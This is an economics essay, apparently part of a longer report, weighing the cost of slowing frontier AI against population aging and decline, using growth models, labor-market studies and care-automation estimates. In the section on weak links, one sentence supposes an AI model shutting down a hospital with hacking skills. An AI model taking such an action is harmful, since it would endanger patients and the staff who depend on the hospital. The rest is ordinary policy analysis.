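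This loss comes mostly from the end of population growth and less from aging itself. By the formula, a country with a constant population and a stable age structure would also have a low startup rate, 9 percent in the example. Shrinkage accounts only for the further fall to 8.1 percent.

### A model of a shrinking world

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), the Stanford economist Charles Jones works out what would happen to living standards if the population shrank forever. He uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which people produce ideas, ideas get harder to find, and long-run growth depends on population growth.

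The model starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of other goods. Making a million workers more productive with computers takes a million computers, but a single new idea can make all of them more productive. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which Jones calls *A*, and in the simplest version it is proportional to *A*.

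The next equation describes how quickly people add to the stock:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ ÷ A^β

*N* is the population, and *α* measures how productive people are at finding ideas. The exponent *λ* is below 1 if people who work at the same time often duplicate each other's discoveries, and above 1 if they help each other enough to outweigh that. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Jones uses estimates from Bloom and colleagues, who put *β* at about 3 when *λ* is 1. At that value, each time productivity doubles, it takes eight times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate.

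A growing population can keep up with this. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3, productivity grows steadily at a third of the rate at which the number of researchers grows, so growth of 1 percent a year requires 3 percent more researchers every year. But if the population falls at a constant rate *η*, fewer and fewer people look for ideas that are harder and harder to find. Growth slows toward zero, and income per person levels off while the population dwindles. Jones calls this the Empty Planet. The path of income is

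income after t years = income today × [1 + (g ÷ (γ × η)) × (1 − e^(−λ × η × t))]^(γ ÷ λ)

where *g* is today's growth rate and *γ* is *λ* ÷ *β*. If income grows by 1 percent a year today and the population falls by 1 percent a year, this becomes

income after t years = income today × [1 + 3 × (1 − e^(−0.01 × t))]^(1/3)

The part in square brackets approaches 4, so income approaches 1.59 times today's level (the cube root of 4). With Jones's other pair of values, a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2, income approaches 1.91 times today's level. Jones therefore finds that people would end up 60 to 90 percent richer than today and then stay there. Even if ideas did not get harder to find, income would level off at 2.7 times today's level.

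Jones writes that productivity would take 85 to 133 years to get halfway to its final level, but those figures fit a population that falls by 0.5 percent a year. At the 1 percent annual decline assumed in the 60 to 90 percent result, his formula gives about 49 to 73 years, so growth would fade sooner than he suggests.

The model leaves out several things that might soften the result. When a population shrinks, each worker has more machines and buildings to use, but Jones argues that this gain would not keep growing, because capital wears out at 3 to 5 percent a year or more and populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent. He also doubts that better education can make up for falling numbers forever, because every child starts out knowing nothing and sixteen years of schooling can probably take each generation only to about the same high level.

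A country can put more of its people into research, though. If the average OECD country raised its research spending from 2.7 percent of GDP to South Korea's 5 percent, and got proportionally more research for it, that would make up for about sixty years of 1 percent annual population decline. Sam Kortum, a Yale economist, thinks there is a lot of room for this. "We hardly tap the potential ingenuity already on Earth," Kortum (2022) wrote in his conference comments on *The End of Economic Growth?*. He accepts that such gains eventually run out, but they delay the problem.

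In a fuller version of the model, people choose how many children to have. They ignore the ideas their children would contribute to everyone else, so they have too few, and a government could help by paying them to have more. Jones finds that this works only if the government starts early enough. Once knowledge per person is very high, an extra person adds so little to it that even the best policy lets the population shrink. Kortum questions whether this would be so bad, writing of the last million people on Earth that he was "not sure I care if they're only 2.7 times richer than us."

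### The loss during a pause

A slowdown in AI development would last for a small part of the period Jones has in mind. What matters for the cost of delay is how far a shrinking society falls behind one with a constant population before stronger AI arrives. If *η* is zero, the formula for income becomes

income after t years = income today × (1 + 0.03 × t)^(1/3)

The table compares the two paths, with income as a multiple of today's.

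| Years from now | Constant population | Population falling 1 percent a year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.091 | 1.087 | 0.4 percent |
| 20 | 1.170 | 1.156 | 1.2 percent |
| 50 | 1.357 | 1.297 | 4.5 percent |
| 100 | 1.587 | 1.425 | 10.2 percent |

After a two-year pause, the gap would be about 0.02 percent. It starts small because losing 1 percent of researchers reduces growth only from 1 percent a year to 0.99 percent. The gap then widens by more each year, because the shortfall of researchers grows and each year's lost ideas add to the earlier losses.

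The loss after a decade is small with any of the values considered here. With a *λ* of 0.75 and a *β* of 2, the gaps after 10, 20 and 100 years are 0.3, 1.0 and 10.4 percent. If ideas did not get harder to find, they would be 0.5, 1.9 and 31 percent. The loss over a century therefore depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists can only estimate from the past.

The assumption that world population falls by 1 percent a year from now on is also much harsher than the UN's projections, in which it grows until 2084. Even the 63 countries and areas where population has already peaked will shrink by only about 0.5 percent a year over the next three decades. If the whole world shrank at that rate, the gaps would be 0.2 percent after 10 years, 0.6 percent after 20 and 5.6 percent after 100. Aging makes the outlook somewhat worse, because the working-age population starts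 to fall before the total does. Jones's model leaves out this effect because it does not distinguish people by age.

The constant-population column shows a bigger loss. Growth slows there too, because ideas keep getting harder to find and the number of people looking for them no longer rises. If income kept growing by 1 percent a year, it would be 2.7 times today's level after a century, but with a constant population it reaches only 1.6 times. Most of the slowdown that Jones's model predicts would therefore happen even if the population neither shrank nor aged.

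### Whether each life is poorer

Kevin Kuruc, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, accepts equations like Jones's but disputes what they mean for people. A smaller population takes longer to discover a given idea, but fewer people live through each year of waiting. Kuruc argues in *Population, Ideas, and the Speed of History* (2024) that the two effects cancel out. The economist Edmund Phelps wrote in 1968 that he would not halve the populations of the past for fear of losing Mozart. Kuruc replies that halving them would only delay the expected date of a Mozart's birth, and that the same number of people would live before him.

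If *λ* is 1, the stock of ideas depends only on how many person-years people have lived so far:

A = (β × θ × person-years + A₀^β)^(1/β)

Here *θ* measures how many ideas a year of life contributes and *A₀* is the starting stock. Time does not appear in the formula. A population that falls by 1 percent a year forever lives exactly as many person-years in total as a constant population lives in one century. In Jones's model, its income therefore ends at 1.59 times today's level, the level the constant population reaches after 100 years.

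Kuruc gives another example with overlapping lives. Suppose 20 billion people will ever live, for 100 years each, and discovering some life-improving technology takes a trillion person-years. If 10 billion people live in the first century and 10 billion in the second, the discovery comes just as the first group dies, so half of all people never have the technology and the other half have it all their lives. If all 20 billion live at the same time, the discovery comes after 50 years, and everyone has it for half of their life. Either way, people live a trillion person-years without the technology and a trillion with it.

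In Kuruc's model, the share of people who do research does not depend on the size of the population. A bigger market rewards inventors more, which could draw a larger share of people into research, but Kuruc argues that it also raises the wages inventors could earn in other jobs. He grants that the share may depend on how fast the population grows, the effect that Karahan and colleagues and Peters and Walsh study.

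The result fails if researchers achieve more by working at the same time (a *λ* above 1), because larger populations then make each life richer. Most economists who estimate or assume a value put it below 1, which would mean that a smaller population makes each life slightly better. The result also fails if people forget useful knowledge, because those who live long after a discovery may no longer benefit from it. With a *λ* of 0.75, Kuruc finds that a smaller population is better for each person if 0.1 percent of knowledge disappears every year, and worse if 0.3 percent does. Nobody has measured this rate precisely enough to tell which case applies. Finally, if something like an asteroid will end humanity on a fixed date, a smaller population has fewer lives before then and misses the richest ones.

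Kuruc's argument applies less well to people who are already alive, because they will not live to benefit from ideas delayed to a later century. He acknowledges that they might hope for larger generations to follow them, since more inventions would then come within their lifetimes. For anyone who counts only the interests of existing people, his argument is not a reason to discount the gaps in the table.

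The argument also does not show that delaying AI is harmless. When low fertility delays ideas, it also delays people. A slowdown in AI delays the ideas without moving any births to a later date, so everyone who lives during it goes without them. If the population is shrinking, though, a later slowdown affects fewer people. After 35 years of 1 percent annual decline, each year of delay would affect about 30 percent fewer people.

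### Machines that do research

Jones's equation counts people because people have so far been the source of ideas. If an AI model could do a researcher's whole job, the number of people would matter much less:

growth rate of A = α × (people + machines)^λ ÷ A^β

If the world has 10 million researchers, a population decline of 1 percent a year removes 100,000 of them in the first year and about 950,000 over ten years. A company that has trained a capable model can run many copies of it, so it could replace these researchers as fast as it could supply the computing power. Jones named AI in the 2022 paper as one reason the Empty Planet might never happen. He made the point again in 2024, saying that slower population growth might matter much less once machines can come up with ideas, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic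 policy institute, SIEPR.

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) described giving OpenAI's o1 Pro a problem in growth theory that had taken him a couple of hours at the whiteboard that morning. In five minutes, the model produced five pages of equations and the right answer. Jones said he had since seen it make mistakes but used it all the time, and he thought it possible that a model would do everything he does within two to ten years.

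A machine that does most of a researcher's job has a more limited effect. Someone may still have to choose the question, run the experiment or recruit the patients. Jones calls such tasks weak links, because they limit the output of everything else. Suppose that research consists of machine tasks and human tasks in equal parts, and that neither is of much use without the other:

research output = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ machine work + 1 ÷ human work)

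If both kinds of work start at 1, research output is 1. If machine work becomes unlimited, output rises only to 2, then falls by 1 percent a year along with the population and returns to 1 after 69 years. Partial automation therefore postpones the Empty Planet, which only full automation prevents. But 69 years is much longer than most proposed slowdowns, so even partial automation would make up for the researchers missing during such a slowdown.

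*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates how quickly the weak links might disappear. In its model, machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, and new ideas lead to better machines, which help produce more ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy progress like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last human tasks. The history behind these estimates is shaky, since Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic." *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) likewise argues that large gains won't come until machines can do the vast majority of production and research tasks.

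The same study gives a reason to avoid very long halts. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing kinds of machines kept improving, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. A slowdown in frontier AI would be much milder, since existing models could still take over new tasks. If the population fell by 1 percent a year for ten years, each remaining researcher would have to get about 10 percent more done to make up for the missing ones. Existing models can probably make up that difference in mathematics and programming, but this is less certain in medicine, where trials take years however quickly someone designs them.

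Using AI in research could bring far greater benefits than this, but a country with a stable population would enjoy them too. Jones's equations make it possible to separate this general benefit from the part that depends on population decline. The table shows how much lower income would be after a ten-year halt in which researchers had no help from AI than if they had that help from the start.

| What AI would have done | Loss with a constant population | Loss with a population falling 1 percent a year |
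|---|---|---|
| Tripled the output of every researcher | 11.9 percent | 11.5 percent |
| Added machine researchers, twice as many as there are human researchers today | 11.9 percent | 12.0 percent |

The halt is expensive in every case, and demographic decline barely changes the cost. If AI is a tool for researchers, decline lowers the cost, because a shrinking country has fewer researchers to use it. Decline raises the cost slightly if AI replaces researchers. In the extreme case, machines would do so much research that the number of people made no difference, and the two societies would be equally rich with AI. Without AI, the shrinking society would be 0.4 percent poorer than the other after ten years, as in the earlier table, and 4.5 percent poorer after fifty. The supply of ideas therefore gives an aging world a substantial extra reason to avoid a ban that lasts for generations, but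 almost none to avoid a pause of a few years.

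## How far AI can replace the missing workers

An aging country is more likely to run short of nurses, carers and farm workers than of researchers. AI can help by doing the jobs that retiring people leave or by freeing people in other jobs to take them.

### The matching problem

Suppose an economy has 60 office workers and 40 people in hands-on jobs such as nursing and farming, and each produces the same value. Ten of the hands-on workers retire and nobody replaces them. AI then makes every office worker 20 percent more productive, so 50 can do what 60 did before. If the other ten retrain as nurses and farm workers, the economy produces what it did before the retirements. If they stay in their office jobs, office output rises by 20 percent and hands-on output falls by 25 percent. Total output, at the old prices, rises by 2 percent, so a forecaster who looked only at the total would wrongly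 conclude that AI had made up for the retirements.

In *Old workers, young machines*, a September bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, Rees (2026) finds that the industries where AI and robots can most easily replace workers, such as finance, mostly have young workforces. Agriculture and health care have older workforces and employ a great many people, but they are harder to automate. Rees still thinks AI and robots could offset the economic effects of an aging workforce, but that depends on which industries are aging. In the richest countries, farming employs only a few percent of workers, so health care matters much more.

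*The OECD AI exposure measure* compares AI's abilities in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation requires. AI comes closest to meeting the requirements of routine information-processing and administrative jobs.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* reports on a study of South Korea by the International Monetary Fund and the Bank of Korea. The study estimates that 27 percent of workers have jobs where AI could replace much of what they do, such as accounting, clerical work and telephone sales. Another 24 percent, including judges and surgeons, have jobs where AI is more likely to assist them. AI affects the work of the remaining 49 percent less, and it can do little about a shortage of those workers.

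### Which age groups AI can replace

The match looks better by age than by industry. *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, a 2026 OECD working paper by André and Schief, uses an international survey of adult skills to estimate how exposed workers of different ages are to AI. It separates automation, in which AI does the work instead of a person, from augmentation, in which AI makes the person more productive. Kovalenko (2026) explains the difference in *ОЕСР*, a Ukrainian summary of the research. Procedural work, such as processing a standard insurance claim, follows a fixed sequence that someone can write down, so AI can automate it. Managing a project under changing constraints takes moment-to-moment judgment, so AI is more likely to assist the person doing it.

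Exposure to the two combined is highest in middle age and lower among the youngest and oldest workers. Differences in education and occupation account for much of this pattern. Exposure to automation alone is highest among young workers and falls quickly with age, because experience tends to complement AI. This second pattern stays about the same after adjusting for education and occupation.

An aging country has fewer 25-year-olds, and AI can do much of the work they do in offices. A law firm that can recruit only half as many trainees as before may manage well with AI and its experienced lawyers, at least until those lawyers retire and the firm has trained too few successors. But the firm's AI does not help a nursing home that cannot find carers. The nursing home benefits only if some of the young people whom law firms no longer hire choose care work instead.

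Young people can make that move more easily than their parents. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* notes that as Americans age, they tend to move into jobs that AI complements, especially if they are graduates. But older workers who lose their jobs take longer to find new ones and are less likely to change occupation or move to another area. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) adds that earlier waves of automation also hurt older workers more than younger ones. The OECD paper warns that AI will require many people to change jobs and learn new skills, and that older societies may be worse at both.

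### Simulations of whole economies

Economists who model whole economies are more optimistic about AI's ability to offset aging. According to Kovalenko, the OECD's researchers estimate that aging could reduce annual growth in income per person by up to 0.8 percentage points in some member countries, compared with an average of about 0.2 points across the OECD. AI could raise growth by up to 1 point a year over the next decade if it spreads as fast as earlier information technology did. The 0.8-point and 1-point figures are upper limits, and the country that loses the most from aging may not gain the most from AI.

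Srinivasan (2026), in the IMF study *Asia's New Growth Challenge*, expects population decline to subtract about 0.3 percentage points a year from Asian growth by 2050, and AI and related technologies to add between 0.2 and 1 point.

Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, model how such gains might arise. Their model follows people of different ages and three skill levels, from when they start work at 21 to a maximum age of 100. AI, which here includes robots, chips and data centers as well as language models, makes production depend more on capital and less on labor, and it helps highly skilled workers most. In the three scenarios, as described in a Chinese press account (Zhou, 2026, *国际货币基金组织：AI能对冲老龄化，却可能让财富向老年人集中*), AI raises capital's share of income two, five or ten times as fast as it has risen in the United States. Che and colleagues consider the slowest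 scenario relatively easy to achieve and treat the fastest as an extreme upper limit. In the model, annual growth is eventually 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than without AI in Asia's advanced economies, and 0.2 to 0.8 points higher in its developing ones.

Japan, South Korea and Singapore adopt AI early in the model because they have plenty of capital and their workers are scarce and well paid. A firm in a young country with low wages may do better to hire more people. Aging therefore speeds up adoption, as it seems to have done with earlier machines, and this part of AI's benefit does count toward the demographic argument. This seems to conflict with the concern in the OECD paper that old societies adapt more slowly. Both could be true if an old country has more reason to adopt AI but finds it harder to reorganize its firms around it. Srinivasan said in October that reforms to raise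 skills and productivity could bring adoption forward "by a decade or more," which is longer than most proposed slowdowns.

At the same event, the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said that advanced Asian economies that captured these gains would "more than offset the demographic pressure," according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026). That is right for a country with Asia's average drag of 0.3 points a year, but South Korea's is much larger. Zhou cites an earlier IMF estimate that aging alone would leave Korean output 16.5 percent lower in 2050 than if the population did not age, or about 0.7 points a year over 25 years. AI reduces the loss to 13.2, 9.5 or 5.9 percent, depending on the assumptions, so it offsets at most about two thirds. Anand, Noureldin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *South Korea's Rapid Aging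 Doesn’t Have to Be Economic Destiny* that AI could add up to 0.44 points a year to Korean growth. They find that South Korea can fully offset aging only if more people also work and if capital and labor move to more productive uses.

Even the two-thirds figure overstates how much AI offsets aging in particular. To reduce the loss from 16.5 to 5.9 percent, AI must raise output by about 12.7 percent. If it raised output by the same percentage in a South Korea that was not aging, the aging country would still be 16.5 percent behind. AI narrows that gap only if it raises output by a larger percentage in the country with fewer workers, for example because firms there adopt it sooner.

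### Who receives the gains

In the IMF model, AI helps old people sooner and more than it helps young people. Firms have to raise money for data centers and robots, which pushes up interest rates and the returns on capital. A 65-year-old with savings benefits immediately. People aged 25 and 45 gain mainly through higher wages, which take longer to arrive, and workers with low or medium skills may earn less for a time. Faster AI progress widens the gap between generations.

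This is partly good news for an aging country, since many of the people who need more care will be better able to pay for it. But the gains go to old people who own assets, and many old people own very little. Development Asia's *Asia's Graying Workforce* reports that 40 percent of older adults in the region it covers have no pension of any kind. Che and colleagues find that governments could redistribute some of the gains, but that doing so would reduce efficiency.

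The SEACEN Centre, a research body for Southeast Asia's central banks, calls the combined effects of technology and aging complex because the two interact. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models one such interaction. AI raises the return on capital by making firms want more of it, while longer lives lower the return by making people save more for retirement. An aging society therefore supplies some of the savings that AI investment requires, at least in Yango's model, which assumes that no money crosses borders.

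People in the model also choose how many children to have. Better AI raises their incomes, which leads them to have slightly more children, while longer lives lead them to have fewer. The rise in incomes and births depends on AI making workers as a whole more valuable, even though it replaces them in some tasks. If AI could replace workers easily enough, wages and fertility would fall instead. Yango considers that implausible because AI would have to replace workers far more easily than economists have measured. But those measurements come from past machines, and the companies building frontier models hope to make AI that can replace workers more easily. The simulated boost to output also fades after the start, so the model is of little use for predicting the effects of AI that keeps improving.

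### Weak links in production

Models of this kind do not easily account for jobs that combine tasks AI can do with tasks it cannot, as most jobs do. Jones's weak-link argument about research also applies to the rest of the economy. Jones points out that a person today has about 100 million times as many transistors on the desk as someone in the 1970s did, but is nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because somebody still has to decide what to compute and act on the answer. As computing gets cheaper, it also becomes a smaller part of the cost of everything else. Despite the spread of computers, information technology's share of the value the US economy produces has stayed at around 3 to 4.5 percent since the 1980s, according to slides Jones presented in February.

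A simple version of the argument assumes that a job needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and that machines do their share instantly and almost for free. Workers then spend all their time on what remains:

output per worker = 1 ÷ (1 − share of working time automated)

If writing software takes 2 percent of all working time, perfect and free software lets the same workforce produce only 2 percent more. Automating 20 percent of working time raises output by 25 percent, and automating half doubles it. Output is ten times as high at 90 percent automation and a hundred times as high at 99 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last share of work. Going from 80 to 90 percent doubles output, as the first 50 percent did.

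The formula is somewhat too strict, because people can change the mix of what they produce. A company that gets software for nothing will find new uses for it. But the formula's logic explains why a partly automated occupation can grow. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would soon read scans better. There are now more radiologists than in 2016, and they earn more. Jones argues that this is because radiologists do much more than read scans, and automating some tasks makes the others more valuable. Pay falls when AI takes over every task in an occupation, as it may for Uber drivers.

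Weak links delay the benefits of AI but not necessarily the dangers. Jones argues that they may even bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can stop a whole chain. For example, a model could shut down a hospital with hacking skills alone, whereas it would have to be good at nearly everything to run one.

### Care work

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much automation elder care would need. If carers remain the same fraction of the working-age population and each old person still needs as much care as today, each carer will have to look after more people as the old-age dependency ratio rises. The next table shows how much of a carer's working time machines would have to take over, based on the OECD's ratios for 2024 and 2054.

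| | Old people per carer in 2054, compared with 2024 | Share of carers' time to automate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 times as many | 28 percent |
| Japan | 1.5 times | 31 percent |
| OECD average | 1.7 times | 40 percent |
| Italy | 1.8 times | 45 percent |
| China | 2.8 times | 64 percent |
| South Korea | 2.9 times | 65 percent |

McKinsey estimated that existing technology could automate 36 percent of hours in American health care and social assistance. That would be enough for the United States and Japan, but well short of what China and South Korea need. The estimate also includes hospital administration, where much of the work is paperwork, while home carers spend more of their day dressing, feeding and lifting old people. The real requirement is probably higher than the table shows, because people over 85 need the most care and their share of the old population is growing.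 Healthier aging or moving more workers into care would reduce it.

Japan has experimented with care robots for longer than most countries, and there they have mostly supplemented staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) used differences in regional subsidies to estimate the effects of robot adoption in Japanese nursing homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, which the study attributes to a lighter workload. Making the job more bearable helps homes that cannot find enough staff, but the robots did not allow homes to care for the same residents with fewer people, which is what a country with a shrinking workforce needs.

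AI software can still save carers time on records and schedules. Hospitals and care homes have been slow to use it, partly because of problems that a better model would not fix. The OECD's *Scaling Artificial Intelligence in Health* lists fragmented data, uncertain regulation and a lack of trained staff among the main barriers.

### Productivity so far

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an IMF working paper based on AI usage data, values the time AI already saves people at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of GDP. If all of that time went into extra output, it would offset about 17 years of the OECD area's average drag from aging. The paper also finds that in many rich countries the gains are spreading beyond a small group of professionals, while in developing countries they remain highly concentrated.

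But much of the time saved may not turn into extra output. An employee who drafts a report in one hour instead of three may still wait a week for approval, and the two saved hours add to output only if the employee uses them to produce something else. GDP may also leave out some of the benefit, for example when a firm gives customers better service at the same price.

Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, as Jones notes, so a small effect from AI in 2026 could still grow. But neither raised US growth above its usual 2 percent a year, and Jones considers it possible that AI will merely keep growth from slowing. The IMF and OECD project that AI will add up to a full percentage point of growth a year, which earlier technologies did not do. The Bank of Canada's *The AI transformation* (2026) describes AI's impact on output and jobs as uncertain.

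### Too few workers or too few jobs

Aging countries face a shortage of workers, yet many people fear that AI will take their jobs. According to Leutenegger (2026), in *Will AI secure or shake Swiss prosperity?*, AI could either keep aging economies growing or cause mass unemployment.

Weak hiring may be an early sign of too few jobs. According to Kovalenko, sectors exposed to AI are creating few new jobs, as one would expect if AI automates the youngest workers' tasks. However, the evidence that AI is the cause is mixed. A firm can cut junior jobs by recruiting fewer graduates, without dismissing anyone, so the harm falls on people who have not yet started work.

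Georgieva raised a similar concern about Asia in a March speech, which appears in the IMF's *Shaping Asia's Future*. She said that demand for high- and low-skilled workers would grow while many middle-skilled jobs disappeared, and that she was particularly worried about entry-level jobs.

Baker regards it as a contradiction to fear a shortage of jobs and a shortage of workers at once. It would be if anyone could do any job, because the pay of office workers would fall and the pay of carers would rise until enough people had changed jobs. But a graduate who cannot find a job in marketing needs years of training to become a nurse, and may not want to. Pay in care is also slow to respond, because much of it comes from governments whose budgets are already strained. An aging country can therefore have unemployed graduates and understaffed nursing homes for years. Whether it does depends heavily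 on what its government pays carers and how many nurses it trains.

The two problems also differ in timing. AI could reduce the number of office jobs within a few years, while the shortage of workers will keep growing for decades in countries such as South Korea and Italy. If AI advances faster than people can retrain, some of the labor it frees will go unused. Slower development would leave less labor unused, but it would also delay machines that could do the hands-on work.

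### Robots that could do physical work

All these estimates may soon be out of date. Korinek and McKelvey, whom Yango cites, found that US spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, and that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000 percent a year. A measure of which jobs AI could do at the start of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to which jobs it could do in 2030, and an even poorer one for 2054.

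So far, AI has progressed fastest in work done on computers. Jones expects it to help invent better robots too, and robots that could safely lift, wash and dress people would overturn Rees's conclusion. Some of the largest labor savings would then be in the industries with the oldest workers. Under the weak-link formula, the change could also seem sudden, because a robot that did half of a carer's work would let each carer look after twice as many people, while one that did 90 percent would let each look after ten times as many.

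Even then, robots would spread more slowly than software. A company can copy a model onto thousands of computers in a day, but somebody has to build, deliver and maintain every robot. Robots that handle frail people must also pass safety tests. A country that expects to need robots in 2040 would want working designs well before then. South Korea and China have the most to gain from care robots, because no plausible amount of office automation would provide the care their old people will need.

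## What a slowdown would cost, and how much of the cost is due to aging

A country that wants working care robots by 2040 needs better AI, factories to build the robots, and nursing homes willing to use them. A slowdown in frontier AI delays only the better AI. Companies could still sell existing models, make them cheaper to run and build them into hospital software, and engineers could keep improving robot hands, batteries and sensors.

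It is sometimes hard to separate AI for elder care from the frontier AI that a slowdown would limit. A robot that can safely dress a frail person may need software as capable as a frontier model, in which case a limit on training would delay the robot too, unless regulators made an exception. Software that writes a care home's records is easier to separate because the models it needs already exist.

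### How much of today's AI is still unused

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI. By early October 2026, 24.6 percent did, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In health care and social assistance, the share was 27.6 percent. If overall use kept growing at the same pace, every American business would use AI in about nine more years. In the same survey, 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.8 percent of those with 20 to 49, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

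Other counts are higher because they cover different firms. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September, but its data cover customers of the payments company Ramp, who are not a national sample. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted early in the year. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years.

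Even programmers leave much of AI's potential unused. In March, Anthropic compared the tasks that a language model could in theory speed up with the tasks people actually use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematics, models could speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. Models could also speed up the authorization of drug refills, but that task did not appear in Claude's usage data. Anthropic's explanations for such gaps include legal restrictions, specialized software, the need for a person to check the work, and the limits of the models. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because people also use other companies' models.

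To estimate what wider use of AI would be worth, Anthropic had Claude judge how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken with and without AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken an average of about 90 minutes each without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80 percent. Anthropic weighted the savings by how much time each occupation spends on such tasks and by the occupation's share of American wages. It estimated that if the models of late 2025 spread through the whole US economy over ten years and never improved, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year.

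That estimate is too high, because it leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting the output. When Anthropic (2026) allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, the gain fell to about 1 point a year. Allowing for weak links as well reduces it to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, according to The Decoder. Even 0.6 points is three times the average drag from aging in the OECD area, and the gain would last for a decade even if no new models were released. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those Anthropic studied. But most of the gain comes from software, management, marketing and customer service, so it would do more to raise incomes than to staff nursing homes.

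### Why a six-week delay moves the frontier by days

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer. Anthropic must therefore wait about two weeks for each day of delay at the frontier.

Pretraining is only one source of progress. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better training methods to use when pretraining starts in January. They can also continue post-training, which means training an existing model further on particular tasks and on feedback. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into AI researchers better than any human (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Rivals also keep working, so a long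 delay at the leading company mostly changes which company reaches the next level of capability first.

This is why Amodei can call six weeks "very substantial" in such a race. Anthropic could lose much of its lead, while the rest of the world would get stronger AI at nearly the same time as it would have without the delay.

If every company stopped pretraining larger models but kept inventing new methods, progress would slow more, but some of the delay would be temporary. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed common limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that unused methods would pile up. A company that later dropped the limit could catch up very quickly, perhaps almost to where it would have been without a slowdown. This would restore the lost income sooner, but it would also bring rapid progress just as the slowdown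 ended, which would be bad for safety.

Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit improvements in training methods too. That would make the slowdown last, but those improvements often make models cheaper to run, so hospitals and small firms could pay more. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Companies could then use the freed chips to run existing models for customers, which might even make AI cheaper for nursing homes.

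### The cost of delay

Suppose better AI would add one percentage point a year to the growth of income per person. If it arrives two years late, people miss two years of extra growth, and their income is about 2 percent lower than it would have been. For other delays and growth rates, the loss is

income loss = 1 − e^(−extra growth × years of delay)

| Extra growth from better AI | Three-month delay | Two-year delay | Twenty-year delay |
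|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year | 0.1 percent | 1.0 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 point | 0.25 percent | 2.0 percent | 18 percent |
| 2.7 points | 0.7 percent | 5.3 percent | 42 percent |
| 5.3 points | 1.3 percent | 10 percent | 65 percent |
| 11 points | 2.7 percent | 20 percent | 89 percent |

The lowest growth rate is the median forecast of AI's effect on total factor productivity in *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. The three highest come from a talk Jones gave in May. In the scenario where the whole economy progresses like the computer industry, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 4.7, then 7.3 and eventually 13 percent.

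Jones expects weak links to make any such explosion gradual, so the losses from a delay would also build up gradually. If AI merely continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in his model rises to 2.3 percent, then 2.6 percent and much later 3 percent. A two-year slowdown delays that path by two years. Income is 0.6 percent lower as a result when growth would have been 2.3 percent, and 2 percent lower when growth would have been 3 percent.

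How long the loss lasts depends on what AI does to growth. Suppose the extra point of growth lasts for ten years, so that income ends up about 10 percent higher. A society that starts two years late gets to the same level two years late, and then the gap is closed. Over the whole period,

total loss = final gain in income × years of delay

which comes to 20 percent of one year's income, spread over twelve years. A three-month delay would cost 2.5 percent of a year's income, or about nine days' worth, and a twenty-year delay would cost two full years' income. If AI raises growth permanently, the gap stays open unless developers catch up after the slowdown.

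The table also assumes that all the extra growth would come from models that do not exist yet. If the spread of existing models already supplies 0.6 to 0.8 points of the one-point gain, a two-year slowdown costs between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of income instead of 2 percent. The spread of existing models would offset a smaller share of the cost of a long ban, because firms would eventually run out of new uses for them. If it supplied 0.7 points a year for ten years and nothing for the next ten, a twenty-year ban would cost about 12 percent of income. In Jones's fastest scenario, it makes little difference, since no current model could produce growth of 13 percent a year.

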